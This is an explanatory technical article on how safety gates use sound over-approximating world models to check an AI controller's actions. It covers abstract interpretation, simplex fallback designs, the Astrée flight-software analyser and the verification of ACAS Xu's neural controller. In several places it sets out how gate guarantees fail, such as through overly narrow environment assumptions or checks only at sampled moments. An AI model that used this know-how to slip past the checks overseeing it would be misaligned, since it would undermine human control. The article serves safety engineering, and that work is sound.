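# Sound Over-Approximation in World Models That Gate AI Actions

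## Soundness, over-approximation and gates: the basic ideas

A world model describes which states can follow from a given state and action. Engineers write some world models by hand, such as the equations of motion for an aircraft, and train others from data. A gate is a separate program that uses a world model to predict the results of an AI system's proposed action, then allows, changes or refuses the action. Roboticists call it a safety filter. F-16 fighter jets have carried one since 2014, and a 2024 proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI would use similar gates for far more capable AI systems.

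A gate that predicts only the most likely outcome will let through an action that usually works but occasionally kills someone. Program analysis, the study of how to prove facts about software without running it, takes a stricter approach. The analyser reasons about a simplified model that includes every behaviour the real program could have, plus some it could not. This larger set of behaviours is called an over-approximation. If it contains nothing bad, the program does nothing bad either, even on inputs nobody tested. It is an open question how much of this approach still works when the model describes a road or a company's computer network, and when a neural network has learned the model from examples.

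### Concrete and abstract states

A concrete state is a state of the real system in full detail. For a robot in a corridor, it includes the robot's exact position and speed, its battery charge and the angle of every wheel. There are far too many concrete states to check one at a time. An abstract state is a simplified description that stands for a set of concrete states, such as "the position lies between 2 and 3 m".

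In a 1977 paper, Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised reasoning with such descriptions as a theory called abstract interpretation. The theory uses two maps between concrete and abstract states. The abstraction map, α, takes a set of concrete states and returns the tightest abstract state that covers it. For the positions 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9 m, this is the interval from 2.1 to 2.9 m. The concretisation map, γ, takes an abstract state and returns every concrete state it covers, which here means all positions in that interval. Applying α and then γ may add states, such as 2.5 m in this example, but never loses one, so S ⊆ γ(α(S)) for every set S of concrete states.

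Now let the system move. Write F for the concrete step, which takes a set of states and returns every state that can come next, and F♯ for the abstract step, which the analyser computes on descriptions. The abstract step is sound if, for every abstract state a,

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

The description that the analyser computes from a must cover every state the system can reach in one step from any concrete state that a stands for. If the first description covers every starting state, and each abstract step covers every concrete step, then the descriptions cover the real system after any number of steps. Cousot (2007) states a condition of the same form for a whole analysis, requiring the concrete behaviour to lie inside the concretisation of the abstract result.

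Soundness is thus the property that no real behaviour is left out. Some research on generative models uses the word for the converse, that everything the model generates is possible. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) calls a chess-playing sequence model sound if every move it generates is legal, even if it never generates some legal moves. A gate that relied on a model sound only in this second sense could miss a future in which something breaks.

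Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* illustrates soundness by drawing each possible run of a program as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. Testing checks only some of the curves, so it can miss one that enters the zone. Checking only the start of every curve misses later errors. A sound abstraction covers all the curves with a larger region, so if that region doesn't touch the forbidden zone, no curve does.

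### Why false alarms are unavoidable

The larger region may touch the forbidden zone even when no real curve does. The result is a false alarm, a warning or refusal caused only by behaviour that cannot occur. An over-approximation is more precise when it adds fewer impossible behaviours. Ideally, a tool would be both sound and perfectly precise.

No such tool can exist for programs in general. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. ("Non-trivial" means that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.) In the case of safety, the reason is that for any program P, we can build a robot controller that keeps the robot still while running P and drives it into a wall if P finishes. This controller is safe exactly when P never finishes. A tool that always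 judged controllers correctly could therefore determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

So every automatic tool fails on some programs, and its designer can only choose how. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* gives three options. The tool may run forever, miss errors because it leaves out some executions, or report errors that cannot happen. A gate has to answer before the action is due, so it cannot run forever. The remaining choice is between missed dangers and false alarms, and sound analysis accepts the false alarms. The theorem does not fix how many there must be. Tools with very few false alarms exist, but they are designed for particular families of programs and particular kinds of error.

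Physical systems bring the same difficulty. Engineers often describe a computer-controlled machine as a hybrid automaton, a model that mixes continuous motion with sudden switches of mode. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) notes that whether such a model can reach a given bad state is undecidable in general. Current methods therefore over-approximate the states it can reach within a limited time. The theorem does not apply to models with finitely many states, because a computer can in principle visit every one, but in practice the number of states tends to grow too large for that.

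Over-approximation is also better suited to proving that nothing bad ever happens than to proving that a task gets done. Extra behaviours can raise a false alarm but cannot hide a real danger. However, if a robot's predicted positions include its charging dock, the dock may be an impossible position that the approximation added. Proving that every predicted behaviour ends at the dock would be enough, but the added behaviours usually include one that stalls on the way, so the proof rarely succeeds. A deadline helps because missing it is a definite bad event. Maderbacher and colleagues check requirements such as "the robot docks within ten seconds" by adding a clock and a failure state to the model.

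A gate that refuses every action is sound. Any report of a gate's safety therefore also needs to give the gate's conservatism, which is the share of safe actions it refuses.

### A robot and a wall

A robot in a corridor is within 0.1 m of the 0 m mark. It proposes to drive forward for three seconds, and the world model bounds its speed between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s. The abstract state is an interval of positions, initially [−0.1, 0.1]. Each second of driving adds 1.0 m to the lower end and 1.2 m to the upper end, giving [0.9, 1.3], then [1.9, 2.5] and finally [2.9, 3.7]. Together with the positions in between, these intervals cover the reachable set, which is all the states the system can reach from its starting states within the given time.

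If there is a wall at 3.5 m, the interval extends beyond it and the gate refuses the move. If the robot's true speed is 1.0 m/s, it would have ended up between 2.9 and 3.1 m, so the refusal was a false alarm. A measurement that narrowed the speed to between 1.0 and 1.1 m/s would lower the interval's upper end to 3.4 m, and the gate would allow the move.

If the wall is at 3.8 m, the gate allows the move, and the proof is correct within the model. But if the floor slopes and the true speed can be 1.3 m/s, the robot could reach 0.1 + 3 × 1.3 = 4.0 m and hit the wall. The maximum speed of 1.2 m/s was an environment assumption, a statement about the world that a proof uses without checking.

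Operators notice and complain when a speed range is too wide, because the gate refuses more actions. A range that is too narrow causes no visible problem until there is a crash, and until then the gate's permissiveness looks like an advantage.

Intervals can also lose precision even when their bounds are accurate. Suppose the robot is carrying a box, and after three seconds both are somewhere in [2.9, 3.7]. An analyser that keeps only these two intervals must conclude that the robot and the box may be up to 0.8 m apart, although the robot is still holding the box. The intervals do not record that the two positions are equal. Richer abstract states record such relations, for example as bounds on the difference between two variables, but they take more computing time.

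### Gates with a fallback

The robot's interval grows by 0.2 m with every second of driving. After a minute it is more than 12 m wide, and a gate that had to predict the whole minute would reject nearly every action. Designers avoid this with a fallback, a simple, trusted controller or action that takes over when the gate rejects an action. For a robot in a corridor, the obvious fallback is to brake.

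A fallback helps only if it starts in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. In the paper's idealised version, where maximum braking is one unit of acceleration, a vehicle at distance d from the wall can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2d). An action that breaks no rule now can therefore still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

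The gate therefore has to keep the system inside the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines this set exactly. Let C be the set of acceptable states, and let S₀ be a smaller set inside C that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control, such as the states where it is stationary and clear of the wall. A state is in the recoverable set for a time T if the fallback, starting from that state, keeps the system in C throughout T and has it in S₀ at the end.

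The gate can now guarantee safety for all time by predicting only a short way ahead, without predicting what the AI will propose later. At each check, it predicts one step of the proposed action followed by the fallback. If that combined run stays in C and ends in S₀, the gate allows the step. The fallback is then already known to work from the state the system reaches. At the next check, the gate either allows the new step, if it passes the same test, or runs the fallback verified at the previous check.

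Suppose the robot's brakes slow it by 1.2 m/s every second, so that it stops within 0.6 m from its top speed of 1.2 m/s. A sensor reads its position to within 0.1 m, the gate checks once a second, and the wall is back at 3.5 m. If the sensor reads r metres, the robot can get no further than r + 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.6 metres by driving for one more second and then braking, so the gate allows the step while r is at most 1.6. A robot that really moves at 1.0 m/s passes the checks at 0 and 1 m, fails the one at 2 m, and stops at about 2.4 m. With ten checks a second, the limit on r rises to 2.68 m and the robot stops at about 3.1 m. The gate that had to check all three seconds in advance would not have let it move.

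Engineers call this arrangement the simplex architecture. Maderbacher and colleagues list its three parts: a simple, formally verified baseline controller, an advanced controller that nobody can verify and that may contain neural networks, and switching logic that hands control to the baseline when the system is about to leave the recoverable set. Lui Sha, who originated the design, explains the principle with sorting. A fast but unverified sorting program is safe to use if a verified checker confirms that its output is in order and a slow, verified program can redo the job if it is not. With a physical machine, there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct, but Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that it is enough to establish that the simple controller can recover from the resulting state. He cites the Boeing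 777, which has a second controller built on the long-proven control laws of the Boeing 747. The sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that this second controller can handle.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system predicts the path of that single recovery manoeuvre and starts it when the predicted path, with a buffer, meets the terrain. The calculation doesn't depend on who or what is flying, so the guarantee for a simplex design needs no proof about the AI.

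A fallback adds conservatism, because the gate checks whether the fallback would succeed from the next state rather than whether the proposed action would. Kim and colleagues identify this as a main source of needless refusals. For example, at a level crossing the robot can safely drive straight over the rails but can't safely stop on them, so a gate that checks one step followed by braking never lets it cross. Gatekeeper, one of the methods they compare, searches for the longest stretch of the plan after which the fallback still works, so it can find that the robot can brake safely on the far side. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the proposed action unchanged wherever the one-step check does, and sometimes where the one-step check would not. But gatekeeper must predict further ahead what happens under the plan itself.

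Over-approximation also shrinks the recoverable set, because the analyser must prove that a state is recoverable before including it. Maderbacher and colleagues postpone some of these proofs. When the advanced controller heads for a state outside the proven set, the baseline controller takes over, and the system then tries to prove that state safe. If the proof succeeds, the baseline no longer needs to intervene there.

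*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) gives the switching logic two goals, to keep the system out of every unsafe state and to use the complex controller as much as possible. The second goal also affects safety. In a study during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The developers had test pilots dive at the ground and start the recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

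Some systems lack a fallback as easy as braking. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its safe resting state may be a holding circle, and a spacecraft's may be an orbit. The fallback also needs time to act. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, requires enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays. It also requires fresh estimates of the current state, with justified bounds on their error. If the robot's position reading is a second old, the robot may already be 1.2 m past the position the gate is using.

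### Three links from proof to world

The claim that a gate makes a system safe depends on three conditions, all of which must hold.

The world model must include every behaviour of the real system, and its assumed starting states must include the true one. The model failed this requirement for the robot that could reach 1.3 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues say that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. Their remedy is a model that allows for a range of deviations, as the speed range does, but this leaves open how anyone knows that the range is wide enough. For a hand-written model, physics and measurement may justify the range. A learned model is fitted to its training data, and a good average fit is not evidence that it includes every behaviour of the real system.

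The analysis must also cover the model, which is the condition on F and F♯. Mathematical proof is strongest here, but an analysis that takes shortcuts can still fail the condition. If the robot's plan were to dart forward and come back within one second, an analyser that checked only whole seconds would miss the collision. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking a predicted path at sampled moments does not strictly prove it safe between them, though they consider it sufficient for most practical purposes. Neural networks are harder to analyse because they are large and nonlinear. Even so, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) reports that abstract interpretation has become the most popular framework for analysing networks of realistic size efficiently. A sound analysis of a learned world model establishes what the network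 can output, but whether the world stays within those outputs depends on the first link.

A safety specification formally states which outcomes are unacceptable, and the gate blocks only those outcomes. A robot proven never to hit a wall may still run over a cat if its specification doesn't cover cats. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the system does what is needed. A proof that a system meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is adequate. A workable specification can also differ greatly from the obvious one. For example, the requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Under the first requirement, the developers specified that the automatic recovery must not activate during aerial refuelling, a rule that no analysis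 of flight paths and terrain would have produced.

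## Astrée: proving flight-control software free of run-time errors

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers connect the pilot's controls to the surfaces that steer the plane. In November 2003, the program Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, could not produce a run-time error. The proof took 80 minutes on a PC and raised no false alarms, according to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project page of the École Normale Supérieure, which developed the tool. Airbus began using Astrée on the A380's flight-control code at the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft first flew.

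A run-time error is an operation such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large for its variable. The international C standard specifies which operations have no defined result, so nobody had to write a separate safety specification, although users can add their own rules. The proof covers only these errors and any rules users add, so software that satisfies them would pass even if its control logic would crash the aircraft.

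Like a gate's analysis, Astrée must cover every behaviour of a program while adding few impossible ones. It is not itself a gate, because it checks the program once, before any flight.

### A loop, intervals and widening

The programs Astrée checks consist mainly of one endless loop. At each clock tick, the program reads its inputs, computes its outputs and waits for the next tick. Because no analyser can follow every possible flight tick by tick, Astrée looks for a loop invariant, a description that covers the starting state and, whenever it covers the state before a pass through the loop, also covers the state after it. Such a description therefore holds on every pass.

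*Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, a lecture by Miné, one of Astrée's developers, works through a small example. A variable X starts at 0, and a loop adds 1 as long as X is below 40. An analyser that uses intervals starts with [0, 0]. After one pass X may be 0 or 1, so the interval grows to [0, 1], then to [0, 2], and so on up to [0, 40]. The analyser would need a billion such steps for a loop that counted to a billion, and in some loops the intervals never stop growing.

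Widening lets the analyser stop early by moving any bound that changed between passes to infinity, so [0, 1] becomes [0, ∞). The analyser then checks this interval with one more pass. The loop only runs when X is below 40, so the pass takes in values from 0 to 39 and returns values from 1 to 40. Adding the starting value gives [0, 40], which lies inside [0, ∞), so [0, ∞) is an invariant. It is sound but far too wide. In a second phase, called narrowing, the analyser replaces the infinite bound with the 40 it just computed, which gives the exact range, [0, 40].

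Narrowing can fail to tighten the range. Suppose an endless loop leaves X alone on some passes and adds 1 on others, resetting X to 0 when it exceeds 40. X still stays between 0 and 40. Widening again gives [0, ∞), but the passes that leave X alone preserve that whole range, so narrowing removes nothing. The analyser then raises a false alarm that X might overflow.

Widening in stages fixes this. With thresholds at 10, 100 and 1,000, the upper bound first goes to 10. Another pass can produce 11, so the bound moves to 100. From [0, 100], adding 1 gives at most 101, but the reset turns everything above 40 into 0. Passes that don't change X keep it within 100. So [0, 100] is an invariant. It is looser than [0, 40], but it rules out an overflow, so the alarm disappears.

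### Domains for related variables and for filters

An abstract domain is a family of descriptions, such as intervals, together with rules for computing on them. Intervals treat each variable separately, which is why they could not represent the relation between the robot and the box it was carrying. Flight software has many variables that depend on each other in this way.

*The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues) gives the example of a rate limiter. Its output Y follows a requested value X between −128 and 128, but Y can change by at most D per tick, where D is at most 16. The program saves the old output as S and the gap X − S as R. If R is at least D, the new output is S + D. Y never overshoots X, so it stays within [−128, 128].

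Intervals cannot show this. If Y lies in [−M, M], then so does S, and S + D can reach M + 16. This is true for every M, so no interval is stable. Intervals do not record that R was computed from S, so the analysis cannot use the condition that R is at least D to conclude that the old output was below the request.

Astrée's octagon domain also keeps bounds on the sum and difference of two variables, in the form ±x ± y ≤ c. It can record that R + S lies between −128 and 128, because R + S equals X. When R is at least D, and so at least 0, S is at most 128 and S + D is at most 144. Any interval [−M, M] with M of 144 or more is therefore stable. Because of its thresholds, Astrée computes a bound of 261, which is about twice the true bound but still small enough to rule out overflow.

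Octagons also fail to bound the output of digital filters. A typical filter in control software computes its next output as aX − bY + t, where X and Y are its last two outputs and t depends on the inputs. Take a = 1.5, b = 0.7 and t between −1 and 1. If the analyser tracks only that past outputs lie within ±M, it must allow for a next output as large as 2.2M + 1, so its bound grows without end. The real outputs stay small because X and Y cannot keep taking their worst-case values together.

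Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues solved this in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (2007, first presented in 2003) by tracking the quantity X² − aXY + bY². Without new input, one step of the filter multiplies this quantity by exactly b, here 0.7, so it shrinks. The input then adds at most 1 to its square root. If the square root starts below 1/(1 − √0.7), or about 6.1, it therefore never exceeds that value. The points (X, Y) that satisfy this bound form an ellipse, within which the output stays between about −13.8 and 13.8. The analyzer's actual domain also includes an allowance for rounding errors.

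A user could not have fixed the problem by giving the analyser correct bounds on a filter's output. Cousot and colleagues point out that the interval domain cannot use such bounds, because one step of interval arithmetic produces a range that exceeds them. The analyser needs a description that it can carry from each pass to the next.

### From 1,200 false alarms to none

Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues reported in *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* that an early version of the analyser checked 10,000 lines in under a minute with no false alarms. On the 132,000-line program it raised 1,200 false alarms, which was too many to check by hand. They estimated that a false-alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof.

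The team chose a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so in principle every alarm was false. The engineers traced a sample of alarms back through the code to where the analyser had lost information. They then made a calculation more exact, adjusted the widening or, if no existing domain could express the missing fact, designed a new domain. One repair usually removed dozens of alarms, and sometimes hundreds.

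The early version already had one domain made for control software. An analyser that uses only intervals finds no upper limit for counters of external events, which causes many false alarms. Each counter rises at most once per clock tick, so this domain compares variables with the clock, and users state how long the system can run without a restart. One of the domains the team added next links true-or-false variables to numeric ones. If a program stores whether X is zero and checks the stored value later before dividing by X, the analyser has to track how that value relates to X.

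The computation an octagon requires grows with the cube of the number of variables, and the program had about 10,000 global ones. Astrée therefore used 2,600 small octagons with about four variables each. Only 400 of them improved the result, and using only those in later runs cut the analysis from 100 minutes to 40. The false alarms fell to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. By 2005, Cousot and colleagues reported none on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines, the largest of which took just under twelve hours to analyze.

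In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas write that Airbus needed to eliminate even the few remaining alarms, for safety and industrial reasons. They describe a last round of fine-tuning for each program.

Astrée's results depended on the kind of program as much as on the mathematics. The C standard and the floating-point standard define what each operation does. The flight programs avoid recursion and dynamic memory allocation (requests for more memory while running), and a tool generates most of their code in a few repeated patterns. Astrée stops with an error message if it encounters an unsupported construct. A configuration file gives the range of each sensor input. Astrée assumes these ranges are correct, so the proof does not cover values outside them.

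The team's next project, AstréeA, shows how much the choice of programs mattered. It targets avionics software in which several tasks run side by side under an operating system. Airbus supplied an example of 1.6 million lines. After four years the new analyser could process all of it, but it still raised many alarms, according to *INS*, a page from ANR, the French national research agency that funded the work.

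### Analysers that miss errors on purpose

Most programmers use languages and features that Astrée would reject. In their 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, Livshits and colleagues wrote that they knew of no sound whole-program analyser for industrial-strength programs in a mainstream language. Practical tools over-approximate most of a language but deliberately ignore a few features that experts know are difficult to analyse, and the manifesto calls such tools "soundy". For example, JavaScript's eval runs text as code. If a sound analyser cannot determine the text, it has to assume that the code could do anything, whereas a soundy one may assume that eval does nothing.

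The manifesto argues that assuming anything may happen destroys precision, and that the many impossible behaviours this introduces make the analysis too slow to finish. It adds that many uses, such as code completion and bug finding, can tolerate a missed behaviour. However, it objects that papers mention ignored features only in passing, if at all, although nearly every large JavaScript program uses eval. It asks researchers to name each unsound choice and to compare the analysis with observed program behaviour.

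Facebook's experience with Infer, its analyser for finding crashes, memory errors and similar faults in mobile apps and server code, supports the practical case. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), Distefano and colleagues say they first ran Infer overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it reported to developers, who fixed almost none. They then had Infer comment on each code change during review, and developers fixed over 70% of the reported issues, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms. Developers explained that a report about code they were already working on took little effort to handle, while one about old code meant dropping their current task. By 2019 they had fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer had found.

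When Facebook began converting its Android app to run several threads at once, the Infer team was building a tool to prove the absence of data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. The tool was a year away, and the Android engineers could not wait that long. The team gave up on proof and shipped a race detector, which led to over 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018.

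A fix rate measures whether reports are useful to the people who get them, not how many bugs the tool misses. Facebook counts missed bugs only when they surface in some other way. That is reasonable for a bug finder, since a missed bug leaves the developer no worse off than without the tool, but a gate that misses a danger has approved the action.

Infer is meant to find bugs, but its mathematics tries to prove that they are absent, so it relies on rules of thumb to decide which failed proofs to report. In 2020 Peter O'Hearn, one of its creators, published incorrectness logic, which fits bug finding better. This logic under-approximates, meaning that every state in its description must be one that the program can reach. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, compare it with the usual logic of correctness. If P is the set of starting states and post(P) is the set of states that the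 program can reach from them, a correctness proof needs a description Q with post(P) ⊆ Q, and an incorrectness proof needs Q ⊆ post(P).

For the loop that counts X from 0 to 40, [0, 100] is a valid over-approximation of the values of X, and {0, 1, 2} is a valid under-approximation. If the loop divided by X − 50, the over-approximation would cause a false alarm. The under-approximation would prove a real bug if the loop divided by X − 2, but would miss one if it divided by X − 30. An analyser that under-approximates can skip paths and stop after a few passes through a loop, which makes it fast on large programs.

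In *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) built such an analyser, Pulse-X, and found 15 new bugs in the encryption library OpenSSL, all since fixed. They proved that a run of the program can trigger each bug Pulse-X reports as independent of context, unless the faulty code is never used. In practice they still found some false alarms, all caused by code the analyser had no access to. So a guarantee that every reported bug is real also depends on a correct model.

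### What a learned world model lacks

Astrée builds its abstract model directly from the program text. Some verification tools instead require engineers to write a separate model of the program, which the tool then checks. Blanchet and colleagues rejected this approach for flight software because writing the model could take longer than writing the code had, and checking the model could easily miss errors in the code. Astrée has a rule for each construct of C, and its designers can prove each rule sound against the written definition of that construct. The language standard therefore defines F in the soundness condition F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

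For a road or a company's network, nobody has defined F by writing down every state that can follow from a given state and action. The developers of a learned world model have only recordings of what followed on some occasions, so they cannot prove that F♯ covers F. Bounds on the trained model's outputs do not define F either.

Even a written semantics has to match the machine that runs the program. Blanchet and colleagues warn that on some processors the compiler must avoid an instruction that multiplies and adds in one operation, because it rounds differently from separate multiply and add instructions. Engineers can find and forbid that instruction because the floating-point standard defines the correct rounded result. Developers of a world model have no such standard to check it against.

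A trained network also usually returns a prediction for any correctly formatted input, even one very unlike its training data, whereas Astrée would stop with an error message on input it wasn't designed for. Refinement is riskier too, because false alarms are harder to confirm. Astrée's engineers could read the code to check that an alarm was false before they made the analyser more precise. An engineer who wants to stop a gate from refusing an action has to know that the predicted crash cannot happen, and often the only evidence will be that no such crash appears in the data.

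## ACAS Xu: reachability analysis of a neural collision-avoidance controller

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. In an early prototype, small neural networks chose the advisory, and researchers have since used those networks as a standard test for verification tools.

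The neural networks are the controller, which a gate would normally treat as untrusted. The world model is a set of equations for how aircraft move. So although the controller is learned, every step has a written definition, as every C construct did for Astrée.

### From a table to 45 networks

The original system was a table of scores for each advisory in each situation. Its designers described an encounter between two aircraft by seven variables: the distance between them, the direction of the intruder, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. They computed the scores by working backwards from the possible outcomes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned version with 120 million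 situations still took more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers, for which under 120 MB would have been acceptable. A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed 2.4 MB.

Compressing the table into a network changed some decisions. The two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. A network trained only to minimise the average error matched the table's choice in 72 to 74% of the situations that called for a turn. Julian and colleagues raised this to between 90 and 94% by penalising errors more heavily when they could change the ranking. In simulations the network did better than the table on most measures, partly because it smoothed out jumps between grid points. But because its decisions still sometimes differed from the table's, it needed its own safety check.

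The version that verification researchers study has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

### Bounding what a network can output

Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To prove that a property holds for every input in a range, a verifier has to bound the output over that range.

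An example network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, 2x − 1). Its output, y = A − B, is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1, so its true range is [0, 0.5].

Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. A and B both lie in [0, 1], so it bounds y to [−1, 1]. This bound allows for A = 1 and B = 0, which cannot happen because A is 1 only when x is 1, and B is then also 1. Interval arithmetic discards the relation between the neurons, just as it discarded the relation between the robot and its box.

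Linear relaxation keeps part of that relation by bounding each neuron with straight lines in x. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z can be anything from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Then max(0, z) lies on or below the line that joins its values at l and u. It also lies on or above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives A ≤ (x + 1)/2 and, with α = 1/4, B ≥ (2x − 1)/4. Subtracting,

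y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 3/4.

The terms in x cancel, which could not happen with intervals. For the lower bound, A ≥ x/2 and B ≤ (x + 1)/2 give y ≥ −1/2. The range shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.75].

Splitting the input at 0 removes the rest of the error. For x between −1 and 0, both neurons output 0, so y is 0. For x between 0 and 1, A equals x, and the relaxation puts B between x − 1/2 and x. So y lies between 0 and 1/2, which is the true range.

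Modern verifiers combine these steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a leading tool computes linear bounds, checks whether they settle the question, and splits the input range where they do not. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once.

### Checks on a single network

The first well-known proofs about ACAS Xu used an exact method. Any neuron whose weighted sum can change sign has two modes, zero or active, so a verifier that tried every combination for 300 such neurons would face 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, solves the linear constraints first and splits a neuron into its two modes only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017), which builds on Reluplex, notes that the method can often disregard many of the neurons' nonlinear constraints. Katz and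 colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu prototype and handled networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could.

They checked properties of the form "for these inputs, the output is of this kind". One example is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn. The verifier looks for an input that meets the condition but produces no turn. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the range. (The proof also depends on the verifier's own arithmetic. Bak and Tran point out that rounding errors can make some network verifiers unsound.)

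A controller can pass this check and still cause a collision. The property covers only one run of one network, so it doesn't show whether the turn comes early enough, whether it is sharp enough for the aircraft's speed, or what the network will advise a second later. If the advisories alternated between left and right, each would still be a turn, but the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder.

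### Closing the loop

To rule out collisions, the analysis has to follow the network and the aircraft together. The usual method starts from a box of possible states. It bounds the network's five scores over that box and keeps every advisory that could have the best score. For each of these it moves the box through one second of flight, using equations such as

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = turn rate,

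where v is the speed and θ the heading. It encloses the results in new boxes and repeats the procedure for the next second. The aircraft is safe for as long as no box touches an unsafe state. Most such analyses cover a fixed number of steps and do not use widening to find an invariant for all time, as Astrée does.

Small errors in the enclosures compound. Suppose a system rotates by 45 degrees at each step, and an analyser can describe sets only by boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A square with sides of 1, turned by 45 degrees, has a diagonal of √2, so its enclosing box has sides of √2. At the next step the analyser rotates that whole box, including corners that no real state occupies, so the new box has sides of 2. After eight steps the real square has made one full turn and is back where it started, but the sides of the box have grown to (√2)⁸ = 16. This growth is called the wrapping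 effect.

A neural controller can amplify over-approximation error. A larger box of possible states gives looser bounds on the network's output, so the analysis has to consider more possible actions, and this makes the next box larger still. Frequent control steps give the error more chances to grow.

The simplest remedy is to split the starting set. If the analyser cuts each side of the square into 16 parts, it gets 256 small squares. Each still grows 16-fold, but only to a side of 1, and together they cover a region just under 2 wide instead of 16. The number of pieces rises steeply with the number of state variables. With twelve variables, cutting each into 16 parts would produce about 280 trillion pieces.

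A better description of the set can avoid the problem. A zonotope consists of a centre point plus any combination of some fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The square is a zonotope with two vectors, and it can be rotated exactly by rotating those vectors. For curved motion, a Taylor model writes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial preserves the relations between variables, so wrapping affects only the interval.

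The analyser can also use symbolic propagation, which combines several steps and bounds the final state directly in terms of the starting state, without drawing a box after each step. For example, eight rotations of 45 degrees combine into one full turn, so the box around the result has sides of 1. With a neural controller, however, the combined expression contains a copy of the network for every step, and relaxing each copy adds some error.

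### Unsafe encounters in the prototype

An early closed-loop proof covered Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu with smaller networks, and only with each aircraft at one fixed speed. Bak and Tran report that it took 227 hours of processor time. They wanted to cover the full range of speeds for the ACAS Xu prototype, so they changed the usual method in two ways.

They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network then sees only finitely many inputs, so a computer can run it on each one instead of bounding the values of its neurons. They divided the near-collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, into about 1.27 million small sets and worked backwards from each. For each set they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory, kept the positions where the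 network would have issued that advisory, and repeated the step. If this leads back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the near-collision can happen. If every set runs out of such positions first, the rounded system is safe.

The assumptions favoured the controller. The intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and immediately. Even so, the search usually found a failure within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

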